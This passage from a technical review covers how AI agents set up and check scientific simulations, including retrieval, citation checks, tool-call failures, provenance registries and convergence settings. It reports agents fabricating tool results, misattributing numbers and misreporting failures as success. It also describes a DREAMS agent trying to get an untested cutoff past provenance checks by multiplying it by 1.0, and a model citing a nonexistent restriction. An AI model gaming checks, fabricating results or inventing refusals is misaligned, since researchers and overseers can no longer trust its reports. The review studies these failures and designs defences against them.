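Many agents look for worked examples before they write an input file. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation: software searches a collection of documents and places the best matches in the model's input. To find them, it converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects the words and their typical contexts, and ranks documents by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as that of the query:

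$$\text{similarity}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

Retrieval by vector similarity works well for finding texts on the same subject, but it can miss a one-word difference that decides whether a simulation input file is usable. In OpenFOAM, for example, the solver simpleFoam assumes constant density, while rhoSimpleFoam allows it to vary. Two cases that use these solvers may share most of their text and have similar vectors, even though the settings of one are wrong for the other.

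Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PhyNiKCE*, report an example from earlier work on another agent, MetaOpenFOAM 2.0, in which a search for homogeneous isotropic turbulence returned a cyclone. Homogeneous isotropic turbulence has the same statistical properties at every point and in every direction, whereas a cyclone rotates about an axis. Descriptions of both use the vocabulary of turbulent flow.

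Another possible explanation for retrieval errors is the way models split unfamiliar words. The OpenFOAM term nutUSpaldingWallFunction, a treatment of turbulence near a wall, breaks into fragments such as "nut", "U" and "Spalding", which the search then matches. Even an exact match on a term can mislead. The boundary condition totalPressure needs only a relative pressure if the density is constant, but an absolute pressure and gas properties if it varies. An example from the wrong kind of flow will look complete but lack necessary entries.

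PhyNiKCE, the system that Fan and colleagues built, replaces similarity with physical labels. It draws on about 400 tutorial cases that accompany OpenFOAM and labels each with its solver, its turbulence model and whether the flow is compressible. When the agent needs an example for a file that sets physical properties, the software runs a series of searches and stops at the first that returns anything:

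1. the same solver and turbulence model;
2. the same solver;
3. the same turbulence model and compressibility;
4. the same turbulence model;
5. the same compressibility;
6. any case that contains the required file or entry.

For boundary conditions, the software adds requirements from OpenFOAM's source code because the tutorials do not cover every variant. When a run fails, it searches for the faulty term named in the error log and returns only the few lines about that term. An engineer can trace a setting back to the tutorial it came from.

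Fan and colleagues tested the system on flow around an airfoil and through a nozzle, with 13 combinations of solver, turbulence model and flow conditions. They counted a run as accurate if it was physically valid and matched the published case it was meant to reproduce.

| Retrieval method | Runs | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search, during repairs only | 40 | 5% |
| Rebuilt version of ChatCFD, an earlier agent with simpler search rules, during repairs only | 100 | 26% |
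| PhyNiKCE for the first set of files, ChatCFD's rules for repairs | 100 | 40% |
| PhyNiKCE for both | 100 | 51% |

The full system also needed fewer attempts at repair, on average 9 per case instead of 22 for the rebuilt ChatCFD.

Some of the rise from 26% to 51% comes from supplying examples at all, not from choosing them by physics, because ChatCFD wrote its first files without any retrieved example. The step from 40% to 51% is a cleaner comparison, since only the search rules used for repairs changed. The tests covered just two geometries and used Gemini 2.5 models, which newer models have since surpassed.

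The software can also return an example from the wrong kind of flow when the tutorials contain no better match, because the fourth and sixth searches ignore compressibility. This may matter most for compressible flow, where tutorials are scarce and accuracy was only 40%, compared with 62% for incompressible flow. A stricter design would stop after the third search and report that it had found no suitable example.

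A physically consistent simulation can still solve the wrong problem. In 10 of the 100 runs with the full system, the simulation finished and was physically valid but did not match the request. In one, the airfoil was at 0° to the flow instead of 10°. Someone has to compare the input with the request to find that mistake, because no tutorial can reveal it.

### Checking one citation in four steps

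Suppose an agent reports that it simulated a crystal with a plane-wave cutoff of 40 Ry and cites a paper for this value. The rydberg (Ry) is a unit of energy equal to 13.606 eV, so the cutoff is about 544 eV. It limits the waves from which the program builds the electrons' wavefunctions to those with

$$\frac{\hbar^2}{2m_e}\,|\mathbf{k}+\mathbf{G}|^2 \le E_{\text{cut}}$$

where the left side is the kinetic energy of a wave with wavevector $\mathbf{k}+\mathbf{G}$. The number of waves grows as $E_{\text{cut}}^{3/2}$, so doubling the cutoff gives about 2.8 times as many. With too few, the program still returns an energy, but an inaccurate one.

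To check that a cited paper exists, a program can look up its digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code that publishers register for an article. If the lookup fails, the citation may still be genuine, because the agent may have mistyped the DOI. The next step is to search for the title in more than one index. A Google Scholar listing does not prove that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that appear in other papers' reference lists but match no real publication. The publisher's page or the article itself is better evidence.

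An agent can cite a valid DOI that belongs to a different paper from the one it named, and a check that only tests whether the DOI works will miss this error. The program should also compare the registered title, authors and year with those in the citation, allowing for small differences in spelling.

To check that the paper contains the value, somebody has to open the article and its supplement and search for "40 Ry" and its equivalents, 544 eV and 20 hartree. They also have to read the context, because 40 Ry may appear as a setting that proved too low or as the setting for another material. Some programs also have a second, higher cutoff for the electron density, which an agent can confuse with the one for the wavefunctions.

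Getting the cutoff's unit wrong can have very different effects. If the paper gives a cutoff of 40 hartree and the agent writes 40 Ry, the cutoff is half what it should be, and the calculation may finish with a plausible but wrong energy. If the agent enters 40 in VASP, which reads the number as electronvolts, the cutoff drops below 3 Ry and the result should be obviously absurd. ABINIT, a similar program, reads a bare 40 as hartree. If the intended cutoff was 40 Ry, it is now twice as high, which takes more computing time but doesn't make the result less accurate.

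**Does the cutoff apply to the same pseudopotential?** A pseudopotential replaces the nucleus and inner electrons of an atom with a smoother effective potential, so the calculation needs fewer plane waves. Most elements have several pseudopotentials, some much smoother than others, so a cutoff of 40 Ry may be ample for one and far too low for another, even for the same crystal. The reviewer should compare the exact pseudopotential file for every element, including its version, with what the paper reports. A paper that reports only the element and the functional cannot be used to justify the cutoff.

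| Fault in the citation | Does an automatic lookup catch it? | What a reader must do |
|---|---|---|
| No such paper | Usually | Search by title if the lookup is inconclusive |
| DOI of a different paper | Yes, if it compares title, authors and year | Resolve near matches |
| Paper does not give the value | No | Search the article and supplement |
| Wrong unit or wrong kind of cutoff | No | Read the sentence or table around the number |
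| Different pseudopotential | No | Compare the files used in both calculations |

The agent should save the sentence or table row that contains the value, along with its unit, page and the system it refers to, so that the reviewer has to judge one passage instead of a whole article. A program can then confirm that the quoted passage occurs in the document. None of these steps protects against prompt injection, since a genuine article can also contain hostile text.

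Checking every reference this way would take too long in a report with fifty of them. The lookup takes little effort and can cover them all, but the reading should start with the sources that justify a setting or serve as a benchmark for the result. If the 40 Ry cutoff turns out to belong to a different pseudopotential, the agent can still start a convergence test from that value, raising the cutoff until the result stops changing. The report should then cite the test, not the paper, as the reason for the final value.

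## Calling tools and recording their results

An agent sends every calculation in a study, including convergence tests, to the simulation program through a tool call. The call can go wrong when the model writes it, when the harness passes it on, or when the output comes back, and many of these faults produce no error message.

### The steps of a tool call

Suppose an agent needs the density of an equilibrated electrolyte. It picks an analysis tool, fills in the arguments (a log file and a time window), waits for the harness to run the tool, and reads the result. It may use that density again many steps later.

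| Step | Failure | Example | Usual sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the tool | Wrong or non-existent tool | The agent calls a tool that returns the pressure | Error message or irrelevant reply |
| Fill in the arguments | Valid-looking wrong value | The window covers the first 0.2 ns, while the liquid is still settling | None |
| Run the tool | No call at all | The model writes a plausible density itself | None in the answer; the log has no call |
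| Read the reply | Empty reply taken as an answer | A database search fails and the agent reports that no data exist | None |
| Use the value later | Old value reused | The agent repeats the equilibration but keeps the earlier density | None |

Calls to non-existent tools are the easiest of these errors to stop. Each tool has a schema that lists its arguments and the type of value each accepts, so software can check every call against the registered tools and their schemas. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) places this check before any permission rules, because those rules cover only tools that exist. But schema checks cannot catch a call that confuses the first 0.2 ns with the last, because both are valid time windows.

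### Wrong arguments

Agents recover from a wrong tool more easily than from a wrong argument value. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, stopped agents' runs partway, added a faulty tool call to the history and let the agents continue. With the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a wrong tool hardly changed the share of completed tasks, while a wrong value lowered it by 13 percentage points. Wrong values lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's completion rate by almost the same amount, so a larger model did not help. This is probably because a wrong tool's reply looks out of place, while the right tool given a wrong value still returns the expected kind of answer, but to a different question. GPT-4o's completion rate fell by only about two points in either case, and all the models tested are now old.

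The software between the model and the program can also alter a correct call. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell commands from real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. The agent's shell tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without an error in 80.7% of cases. An agent that writes a simulation input through the shell sends this kind of text, so the harness should read the file back and compare it with what the model wrote.

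### Measuring the effect of one wrong argument

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested how often a single wrong argument spoils the final answer. The agents used simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools, not scientific software. In each test, the harness intercepted the model's first tool call and replaced one important argument with a wrong but valid value. For example, an agent that asked for the weather in London received the weather in Manchester. Gurram compared each run with one in which the same model did the same task without the change.

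A program scored the runs from their logs. It checked which tools ran and with which arguments, whether any changes to stored data were right, and whether the values in the answer came from the correct tool output.

| Runs compared | Pairs | Wrong without the change | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| At least one call ran and none failed the schema check | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% |

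The first row shows an increase of 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 26. The second row is closer to a silent error in a simulation, because the altered call ran normally. In that group, the agents failed two thirds of the tasks they had solved without the change. It was rare for an agent to notice the odd reply and repeat the call.

Two of the seven models seemed almost unaffected by injected errors because they often failed to make valid tool calls. Gemini-2.0-Flash made no tool call in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually nothing to corrupt. GPT-4o-mini often made calls that failed the schema check. A test that measured only the harm from injected errors would have rated both models as robust.

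The measured increase also depended on the scoring method. It shrank from 22 points to 2.5 when three language models judged the same answers against stored reference texts. Those texts described the task but did not give the correct values, so the judges could not tell which city's temperature an answer contained. Someone who reads only an agent's final report would have similar difficulty noticing this kind of error.

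The error rate in unaltered runs was high partly because the harness did not show the models the tools' argument names. Once it did, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28% to 55%. The method also leaves a correct request followed by a wrong reply in the agent's own history. This is closer to the altered shell commands that Yang and colleagues found than to a model's own mistake, which Xiong and colleagues imitated. Gurram also withdrew several claims from earlier versions of the paper, including a 62% probability that an error propagates, after finding that the old scoring did not measure propagation. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about simulation agents, but the size of the gap is a good reason to compare the arguments that the program received with the approved plan.

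### Answers without a tool call

An agent can also report a result without calling the tool. Gurram counted a run as fabricated tool use if it contained no tool output but its answer claimed a result that only a tool could have provided. The rate ranged from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models. These rates are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

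The harness caused most of the missing tool calls. Among the commercial models, no tool ran in 469 runs with an altered-argument test. In 462 of them, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs under this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. A harness can prevent the problem by stopping the model's output after each call, or by rejecting any final answer that follows a call that has not yet run.

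A model can also fail to call the tool at all. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that runs power-grid simulations to decide whether the grid can take a new generator or consumer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), had to find the largest load that one connection point in a standard test grid could carry. Without calling the simulator, it answered about 127 MW, which is about 33 times the simulated limit of 3.9 MW.

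Shamseldein added three defences. The prompt forbids unsupported numbers. Software recognises questions about capacity and starts the simulator without leaving the decision to the model. A final scan looks for numbers with units and attaches a warning if no analytical tool has run. This scan is weak because a single call to such a tool suppresses the warning for every number in the answer.

A later test did not show that the software defences were necessary. DeepSeek-R1 and the related model DeepSeek-V3 each answered eight capacity questions and called the simulator every time, even with the second and third defences switched off. The 127 MW answer is therefore a single observation and does not establish a failure rate. Forced routing is still sensible for a question that always needs the same tool, because it adds little overhead and works whether or not the model would have called the tool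 itself.

*Collider-Bench* (2026) reports how often agents fabricated results in actual simulation work. Its agents reproduced particle-physics analyses, and a language-model judge with access to their transcripts and files labelled 6% of 364 runs as fabricated. Some agents had replaced the chain of simulations with random draws from a probability distribution. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, produced most of the fabrications, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced almost none. Better models may therefore fabricate less often, although the agents in the *MDGYM* tests also reported numbers without computing them.

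### Empty replies

A tool can run and return nothing useful without reporting an error. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested how four older models respond when this happens, using 12 imitation business tools. Every tool reply had a success code but contained only an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code or a record with most of its fields missing. The models acknowledged a technical failure in 43.2% of the 396 valid runs, and Singh classed 56.6% of the runs as fabrication.

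This definition of fabrication is broad enough to include both invented data, such as a balance of $0, and the statement that no records exist. When a tool returns an empty list, that statement may be a fair reading of the reply, so the 56.6% should not be taken as the rate at which models invent numbers. But even a false statement that no records exist can do harm in research. For example, an agent might report that nobody has measured a property when its search of a materials database had actually failed.

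One model also cited a restriction that did not exist, once in the 396 runs but 15 times in 380 when the prompt included a general instruction to protect privacy and data security. An operator who reads such a refusal will look for a permission problem and miss the broken tool.

The best remedy is for the tool to signal clearly that it has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), a benchmark covering 16 subject areas and eight types of failure, found that whether the tool signalled the failure mattered more than the instructions in the agent's prompt. None of the nine agent frameworks it audited specified what a model should do when a tool fails. The code around a simulation tool should therefore check for the expected fields and return an explicit error if any are missing. When a search finds nothing, the code should also report that the search succeeded.

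### Fabricated results in DREAMS

Wang and colleagues met most of these failures while building DREAMS, their agent for density functional theory. According to the University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, a web page about the system, an early version had five recurring faults:

- It reported final values that came from nowhere.
- It invented inputs for later steps.
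- The model did sums itself instead of calling a tool.
- A tool rejected a value and the agent reported success anyway.
- The agent reused results that were no longer valid.

Such faults can be hard to detect from the final result. Wang and colleagues ran the carbon monoxide study on platinum with and without their safeguards, at least three times each. Without them, the agent attempted all 26 essential steps, but only 81% succeeded. Its tests of the required slab and vacuum thickness did not converge, and the agent chose settings that seemed reasonable and continued. Its final energy difference was still within 0.2% of a human expert's because errors in the separate energies partly cancelled, so checking only that number would not have revealed the failed tests.

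DREAMS now stores every tool output in a registry, and only a tool can create an entry. To use a value for a sensitive setting, the agent must supply the value and the identifier of the entry it came from. Software confirms that the entry exists and contains the same value, so the agent has no entry to cite for an invented number. The agent does arithmetic through a tool that checks each input against its entry. Another tool extracts numbers from output files and accepts only those that appear there exactly.

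Language-model judges then assess whether each setting suits its stated purpose and whether the settings are compatible with each other. When the agent submits a report, another judge traces every number back through the calculations that produced it. The supervisor also specifies in advance which quantities a report must contain, so an agent cannot leave out an inconvenient one.

One episode triggered most of these checks. A first test of plane-wave cutoffs between 40 and 80 Ry did not converge, so the selection tool returned no recommendation. The agent still tried to register 80 Ry, first by passing the number through the arithmetic tool unchanged and then by multiplying it by 1.0, but a judge rejected both attempts. It also tried to extract the number from an output that did not contain it. DREAMS let the agent use 80 Ry provisionally in preliminary calculations, but the report judge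 warned that no test supported it. The agent then ran a new test from 85 to 100 Ry and obtained 95 Ry. It also correctly repeated the earlier tests that had used the outdated cutoff.

With the safeguards on, all 26 steps succeeded, but average use rose from 1.8 million to 23.9 million tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Some of the extra work had little scientific value. The report judge rejected a whole round of final calculations because no test had justified their 12 Å vacuum, and the new test showed that 10 Å would have been enough.

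The judges also make mistakes. In 145 test cases, the main judge approved 5 of 83 faulty tool calls and objected to 2 of 62 valid ones. Wang and colleagues refined the judges' rules on these same cases, so the error rate for unfamiliar faults could be higher. The automatic source check covers only the settings that a human expert has listed as sensitive.

### A provenance record for one number

The DREAMS registry is a provenance record, a log that links each reported number to the tool call and file that produced it. Suppose an agent reports a lithium diffusion coefficient of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s for the running example. The invented entry below uses the fields that DREAMS stores and adds a few useful ones.

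| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | D-0042 |
| Tool | Diffusivity fit, version 1.3 |
| Arguments | Lithium ions only; three dimensions; fit from 0.11 to 0.74 ns |
| Input file | Trajectory of the production run, with its hash |
| Output | Slope 0.060 Å²/ps; $D$ = 0.010 Å²/ps = 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s; $R^2$ = 0.98 |
| Sources | R-0039 (production run), which refers to E-0031 (equilibration) |
| Context and reason | Final value from one trajectory; fit range from the written procedure |
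| Time and signature | Added by the harness |

A reader can divide the slope by six, convert the unit and confirm the reported value. The fit covers 10–67% of the 1.1 ns run, as the procedure requires. The hash is a short code calculated from the contents of the trajectory file, so it changes if anyone edits the file. Entry R-0039 should list the force field, time step and temperature of the production run.

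The harness has to write this entry, because a model that invents a result, such as a diffusion coefficient, could also invent the log entry for it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a way to do this, in which the harness runs the tool, hashes its input and output, and signs the record with a secret key. The model receives only the result and the identifier, so it cannot produce a valid signature for a call that never happened. If a simulation agent has shell access, the key must be stored where the agent's commands cannot read it. The harness will still sign false data returned by a malicious tool.

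Each number in the agent's report must refer to the right log entry. *ScientistOne* (2026) tests this with a writing agent that attaches a log line to every sentence containing a number. Software found a matching value, to within 5%, for 627 of 639 numbers. This check helps catch invented numbers, but the matching log line may describe a different quantity.

This gap matters because agents often misattribute real numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that most of the unsupported numbers checked by hand in agents' papers existed in the agents' own files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for matching values accepted 87–95% of the unsupported claims. In the running example, it would accept a diffusion coefficient from the wrong solvent. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by linking the exact claim, the steps that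 led to it, its source passage and the version of the source in one record. For a simulation, the claim should include at least the quantity, unit, material and conditions.

### What the record cannot prove

A complete record proves that a computation ran and produced the reported number, but not that it was the right computation. If a production run used a time step of 3 fs with ordinary hydrogen, the record would accurately document the faulty simulation, with valid hashes and signatures. Repeating the run would not expose the fault either, because the same input would reproduce it. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a related limit of experiment-tracking software, which can confirm that a run is repeatable with the recorded settings, but not that these are the settings the agent claims in its paper.

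Comparing the recorded settings with the approved plan would catch the 3 fs time step if the plan specified 1 fs, but not if the plan also specified 3 fs. The judges in DREAMS also assess the settings themselves, but Wang and colleagues state that even their full set of checks "does not establish the physical correctness of a result".

In a study of how the choice of functional affects the carbon monoxide result, DREAMS used twice the smearing width that the human expert chose and stopped its electronic calculations at a looser threshold than the one recommended for relaxing structures with the simulation software. The effect was small, with an average energy difference of −0.12 eV compared with the expert's −0.13 eV. A provenance record would show both settings, but a reviewer has to know what they do to judge whether they are acceptable.

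## Choosing physical and numerical settings

A setting is unsafe in the physical sense if it makes the result wrong without stopping the run. The test for most such settings is to change the value and check whether the result changes by more than the user can accept.

### The time step and the fastest vibration

In an organic electrolyte, the fastest vibration, which limits the time step, is the stretching of the bond between carbon and hydrogen. Its wavenumber $\tilde{\nu}$ is about 3,000 per centimetre, and the period follows from the speed of light $c$:

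$$T=\frac{1}{c\,\tilde{\nu}}=\frac{1}{(3.0\times10^{10}\ \text{cm/s})\,(3{,}000\ \text{cm}^{-1})}\approx 11\ \text{fs}$$

A common rule of thumb asks for about ten steps per period, which gives a step near 1 fs.

The period is proportional to the square root of the reduced mass, $\mu=m_1m_2/(m_1+m_2)$. For carbon (mass 12) and hydrogen (mass 1), $\mu$ is 0.92. Replacing hydrogen with tritium (mass 3) raises $\mu$ to 2.4, which lengthens the period by a factor of 1.6 to about 18 fs and makes a 2 fs step acceptable.

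The same arithmetic explains why a 3 fs step gives wrong results without warning, while a 10 fs step crashes the simulation. If the bond behaves like an ideal spring with period $T$, the usual integration method (Verlet) is stable only for steps shorter than $T/\pi$, or 3.5 fs. Just below that limit, the simulation keeps running but the bond stores too much energy. When the thermostat, the algorithm that controls temperature, holds the atoms' velocities at the right level, a time step of $\Delta t$ makes the stretching energy too high by a factor of $1/[1-(\pi\Delta t/T)^2]$.

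| Hydrogen mass | Time step | Steps per period | Stretching energy relative to the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 fs | 11 | 1.1 |
| Tritium | 2 fs | 9 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary | 2 fs | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary | 3 fs | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary | 10 fs | 1.1 | Unstable |

With a 3 fs timestep, the bonds stretch as if the liquid were hotter than 1,000 K, although the logged temperature is 298 K. This estimate is for ideal springs, so the exact factors will differ in a real liquid.

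Giving hydrogen atoms the mass of tritium is valid while the liquid equilibrates, because in classical mechanics the equilibrium density and structure do not depend on the atoms' masses. The true mass must be restored before measuring diffusion, which does depend on mass. A molecule of dimethyl carbonate with six tritium masses is 13% heavier than a real one, so an agent that keeps them gets the wrong diffusion rate. Skipping the substitution is less harmful. A single-agent version of Paimon skipped it in four of 30 runs, and Park and colleagues report that this doubled the computing time of the pre-equilibration.

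To test a time step, the agent can switch off the thermostat and track the total energy, which should fluctuate without drifting. Halving the step should reduce the fluctuations to about a quarter of their size. The right value depends on the material. *How anion composition governs structural frameworks and Li-ion transport* (2026), a study of hydrogen-free lithium oxychlorides, uses 2 fs throughout without changing the atomic masses.

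### Force field, ensemble, box and run length

An agent can run a simulation correctly and still get the wrong answer because it chose an inaccurate force field. *A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) compares force-field predictions of lithium diffusivity in 16 solid electrolytes with values from density functional theory. SevenNet-0, the force field in the running example, gave diffusivities that were systematically too high, while the newer SevenNet-Omni agreed well with the reference values. SevenNet-0 probably overestimates diffusivity because it was trained mostly on low-energy crystals and makes the energy landscape too soft, so ions cross barriers too easily.

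The comparison covers solids, so it does not show that SevenNet-0 is wrong for liquids. It does make one of Paimon's successes, reproducing the published diffusivities of Li₆PS₅Cl, less convincing. Paimon and the published study both used SevenNet-0, so their agreement shows that the agent followed the method but is weak evidence about the real material. Recomputing the forces on a few snapshots with density functional theory would be a better test.

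Some force fields have further settings. SevenNet-Omni was trained on several datasets with different conventions, and the user selects one through a "channel". When the oxychloride study compared energies with a public materials database, it used the matching channel and left out the correction for weak attractions that it used for the dynamics. An agent that mixed these conventions would get energies that look plausible but can't be compared.

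The ensemble has to match the quantity under study. At constant volume, a wrong density shows up in the average pressure. A typical organic liquid that is 1% too dense has an excess pressure of roughly a hundred atmospheres. The thermostat's damping time sets how quickly it corrects the temperature. A thermostat that acts too fast disturbs the motion the simulation is supposed to measure, while one that acts too slowly may let the temperature wander for the whole run.

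The simulated box repeats in all directions, so a particle in a small box can interact with its own copies. The oxychloride study uses a box at least 10 Å long on every side to keep lithium ions from doing this. In a liquid, the error in the diffusion coefficient is roughly inversely proportional to the box length. Simulating two or three box sizes and extrapolating to an infinite box removes most of this error.

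How far the ions have travelled helps show whether a run is long enough. With a diffusion coefficient of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s, the mean-squared displacement after 1.1 ns is 66 Å², so a typical ion has moved 8 Å. If the coefficient is ten times lower, as it may be at low temperature, the ion has moved only 2.6 Å and may never have left its initial surroundings. The run would then capture rattling instead of diffusion. Comparing the two halves of a run is a simple test, and repeating the run from different starting velocities is a stronger one.

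### Convergence in density functional theory

A convergence test should vary one setting at a time and track the quantity that the agent will report. The difference between two energies often converges at a lower cutoff than either energy alone, because their errors partly cancel. The stress on a crystal may need a higher cutoff.

The k-points need a separate test, and the right number depends on the size of the repeating cell. A cell twice as long in one direction needs half as many k-points in that direction. If an agent copies a 4 × 4 × 4 grid from a paper on a large cell into a calculation on a small one, the sampling is too coarse, but the calculation still finishes. Metals need dense grids because their electron states change abruptly from filled to empty. Smearing softens that change but introduces a small error. *Automatic generation of input files with optimised k-point meshes for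 Quantum Espresso* (2025) describes a sensible principle from earlier work, which is to sample densely enough to make the k-point error negligible and to accept the smearing error because it is predictable.

Test runs should stay separate from the final calculation. One task in *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics problems, prescribes cutoffs of 40 hartree for the wavefunctions and 160 hartree for the electron density. The agent must also make runs at other cutoffs and k-point grids, but it may not substitute their results for those of the prescribed calculation. The extra runs show whether the prescribed settings were good enough, while using the same settings for every final calculation keeps answers comparable.

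Another kind of convergence can mislead even when all these settings are adequate. The program starts from a guess at the electron density, calculates the forces on the electrons, obtains a new density and repeats until the density stops changing. It then reports convergence, but the state it reached may not be the lowest in energy. *Detecting False Self-Consistency in Density-Functional Calculations* (2026) tested 343 structures from a database. Four calculations visibly failed to converge. For 23 of the 339 that reported convergence (6.8%), a follow-up test found a state more than 100 meV lower in energy.

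An error of 100 meV can change the answer to a scientific question, since the energy difference that DREAMS had to find for carbon monoxide on platinum was only about 130 meV. In the worst case in the database sample, GdCrTeO₆, the reported energy was 5.8 eV too high and the band gap was calculated as 0.06 eV instead of 2.71 eV, which makes an insulator look almost metallic. The study of this sample involved no agents, so the failures come from the method itself. An agent that reads "convergence reached" in the log will miss them unless it restarts the calculation from different initial densities or magnetic moments and compares the energies.

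### Mesh and Courant number in fluid dynamics

In fluid dynamics, the time step and the mesh depend on each other through the Courant number:

$$\mathrm{Co}=\frac{u\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}$$

Here $u$ is the flow velocity, $\Delta t$ the time step and $\Delta x$ the cell size. Air moving at 2 m/s through 1 mm cells crosses one cell in 0.5 ms, so a time step of that length gives a Courant number of 1. Many explicit methods, which calculate each new state directly from the previous one, become unstable above about 1. Implicit methods solve for the new state as a whole and can remain stable at much larger values, but they may blur moving features of the flow without warning.

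An agent that refines a mesh must also reconsider the time step. Halving the cell size in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and keeping the Courant number constant doubles the number of time steps. The run then needs about sixteen times as much computation, which is a strong incentive to stop refining early.

The standard test of mesh resolution compares results from three meshes. Suppose a drag coefficient is 1.30 on a coarse mesh, 1.22 after halving the cell size and 1.20 after halving it again. The change falls from 0.08 to 0.02, the factor of four expected of a second-order method. Extrapolating the trend gives about 1.193 for an infinitely fine mesh, so the finest result is within 1% of that value. If the changes don't shrink in a regular way, the meshes are too coarse for the extrapolation to be reliable.

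Refining a mesh does not help if it describes the wrong shape. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* gives a badly represented obstacle as an example of an error that agents struggle to fix because it goes unnoticed. The cells next to a wall can also be the wrong thickness. Some turbulence models need a first cell thin enough to resolve the slow layer at the wall, while others replace that layer with a formula and need a thicker cell. Changing the turbulence model can therefore invalidate a mesh that was correct before.

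In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often finished runs still gave inadequate results. They scored each OpenFOAM task on whether the workflow finished, whether the solution was numerically sound (for instance, stable and converged) and whether the requested quantity met its criteria. They tested their agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on an existing benchmark, FoamBench, and a harder one of their own, ExtFoamBench.

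| Criterion | FoamBench (126 tasks) | ExtFoamBench (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow finished | 123 | 72 |
| Numerically sound | 94 | 62 |
| Requested quantity acceptable | 55 | 7 |
| All three | 52 | 6 |

On the harder benchmark, 56 runs passed the numerical checks but failed on the requested quantity. In 51 of them, the agent extracted the right kind of number but its value was wrong. Three older agents using the same model passed none of the 100 tasks, even when Yin and colleagues doubled the tolerances. The reference values come from simulations, so an agent with a different but defensible set-up could also fail. This could explain some of the failures, but is unlikely to explain nearly all of them.

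Settings that an agent inherits from a tutorial can also conflict with the request. In one FoamBench task, the user asked for 500 iterations, but the tutorial's stopping rule ended the run after 145 with a normal exit. Saving output too rarely can also distort a result. In another case, an imbalance in the heat flow appeared to be 1.6% when sampled every 50 seconds but was 0.6% when sampled every second.

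### Letting an agent search for a setting

A language model's guess at a numerical setting is a poor substitute for a convergence test, which is a simple procedure. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had five models choose one setting at a time, such as grid resolution, time step or tolerance, for 11 physics simulators. A choice succeeded if the result was close enough to a reference solution. The models' first guesses succeeded in 45–62% of tasks, and the average success rate fell from 64% to 39% as the required accuracy rose from low to high.

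Success rose to 66–81% when models had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each that included a comparison with a run at finer resolution. But most models used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing as a plain scan, which tries a fixed sequence of values until the answer settles. Some skipped intermediate resolutions and stopped at a solution that had not converged. Others began with a needlessly fine grid "to be safe" and then made tiny adjustments. More reasoning effort did not help GPT-5 overall. Examples from earlier runs improved the first guess but made the later search worse, because the models stayed close to the examples.

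The best of the five models was GPT-5 from August 2025, so current models may guess better. Cao and colleagues' advice to have the model call a scanning program does not depend on the model's skill. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) describes a stricter version for a small model. The agent chooses which setting to raise next, from a fixed ladder of values. Before each choice, ordinary code calculates whether the result has converged, so the agent cannot declare success early. The code also rejects any proposal that would make the calculation less computationally demanding. A person still has to set a sensible tolerance for convergence.

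### Three script tests with Paimon

An agent that knows the right settings must still write them correctly in the simulation program's language. Park and colleagues tested this with three LAMMPS tasks: recording the displacement of lithium ions in a liquid electrolyte, recording the heat flux used to calculate thermal conductivity, and depositing copper atoms on a slab of amorphous tantalum nitride. The agent had detailed instructions, so the tests measure its ability to carry out a specified simulation more than its ability to design one.

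In the baseline, GPT-5-mini wrote the script and could search the LAMMPS manual. Park and colleagues first added an annotator, a GPT-5 model that marks the relevant parts of each manual page and adds guidance for the task. They then added the critic, here two GPT-5 models. For the copper task only, they also tried GPT-5.4 in every role. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini date from August 2025 and GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Each rate below is based on 100 scripts, or 50 for the GPT-5.4 set-up.

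| Task | Manual only | With annotator | With annotator and critic | GPT-5.4 in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium displacement | 1% | 66% | Higher still | Not tested |
| Thermal conductivity | 42% | 72% | 95% | Not tested |
| Copper deposition | 0% | 19% | 34% | 64% |

A language model graded the scripts against a checklist. Three human experts independently checked 50 of them by running the simulations, and their verdicts matched the checklist results on all 50. Every script had correct syntax because of the automatic dry run.

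**Lithium displacement.** The instructions told the agent to remove the momentum of the whole system, which stops the liquid from drifting through the box. All 99 baseline failures occurred because the agent confused this with the displacement command's "com" option, which subtracts the average movement of the selected atoms, in this case the lithium ions.

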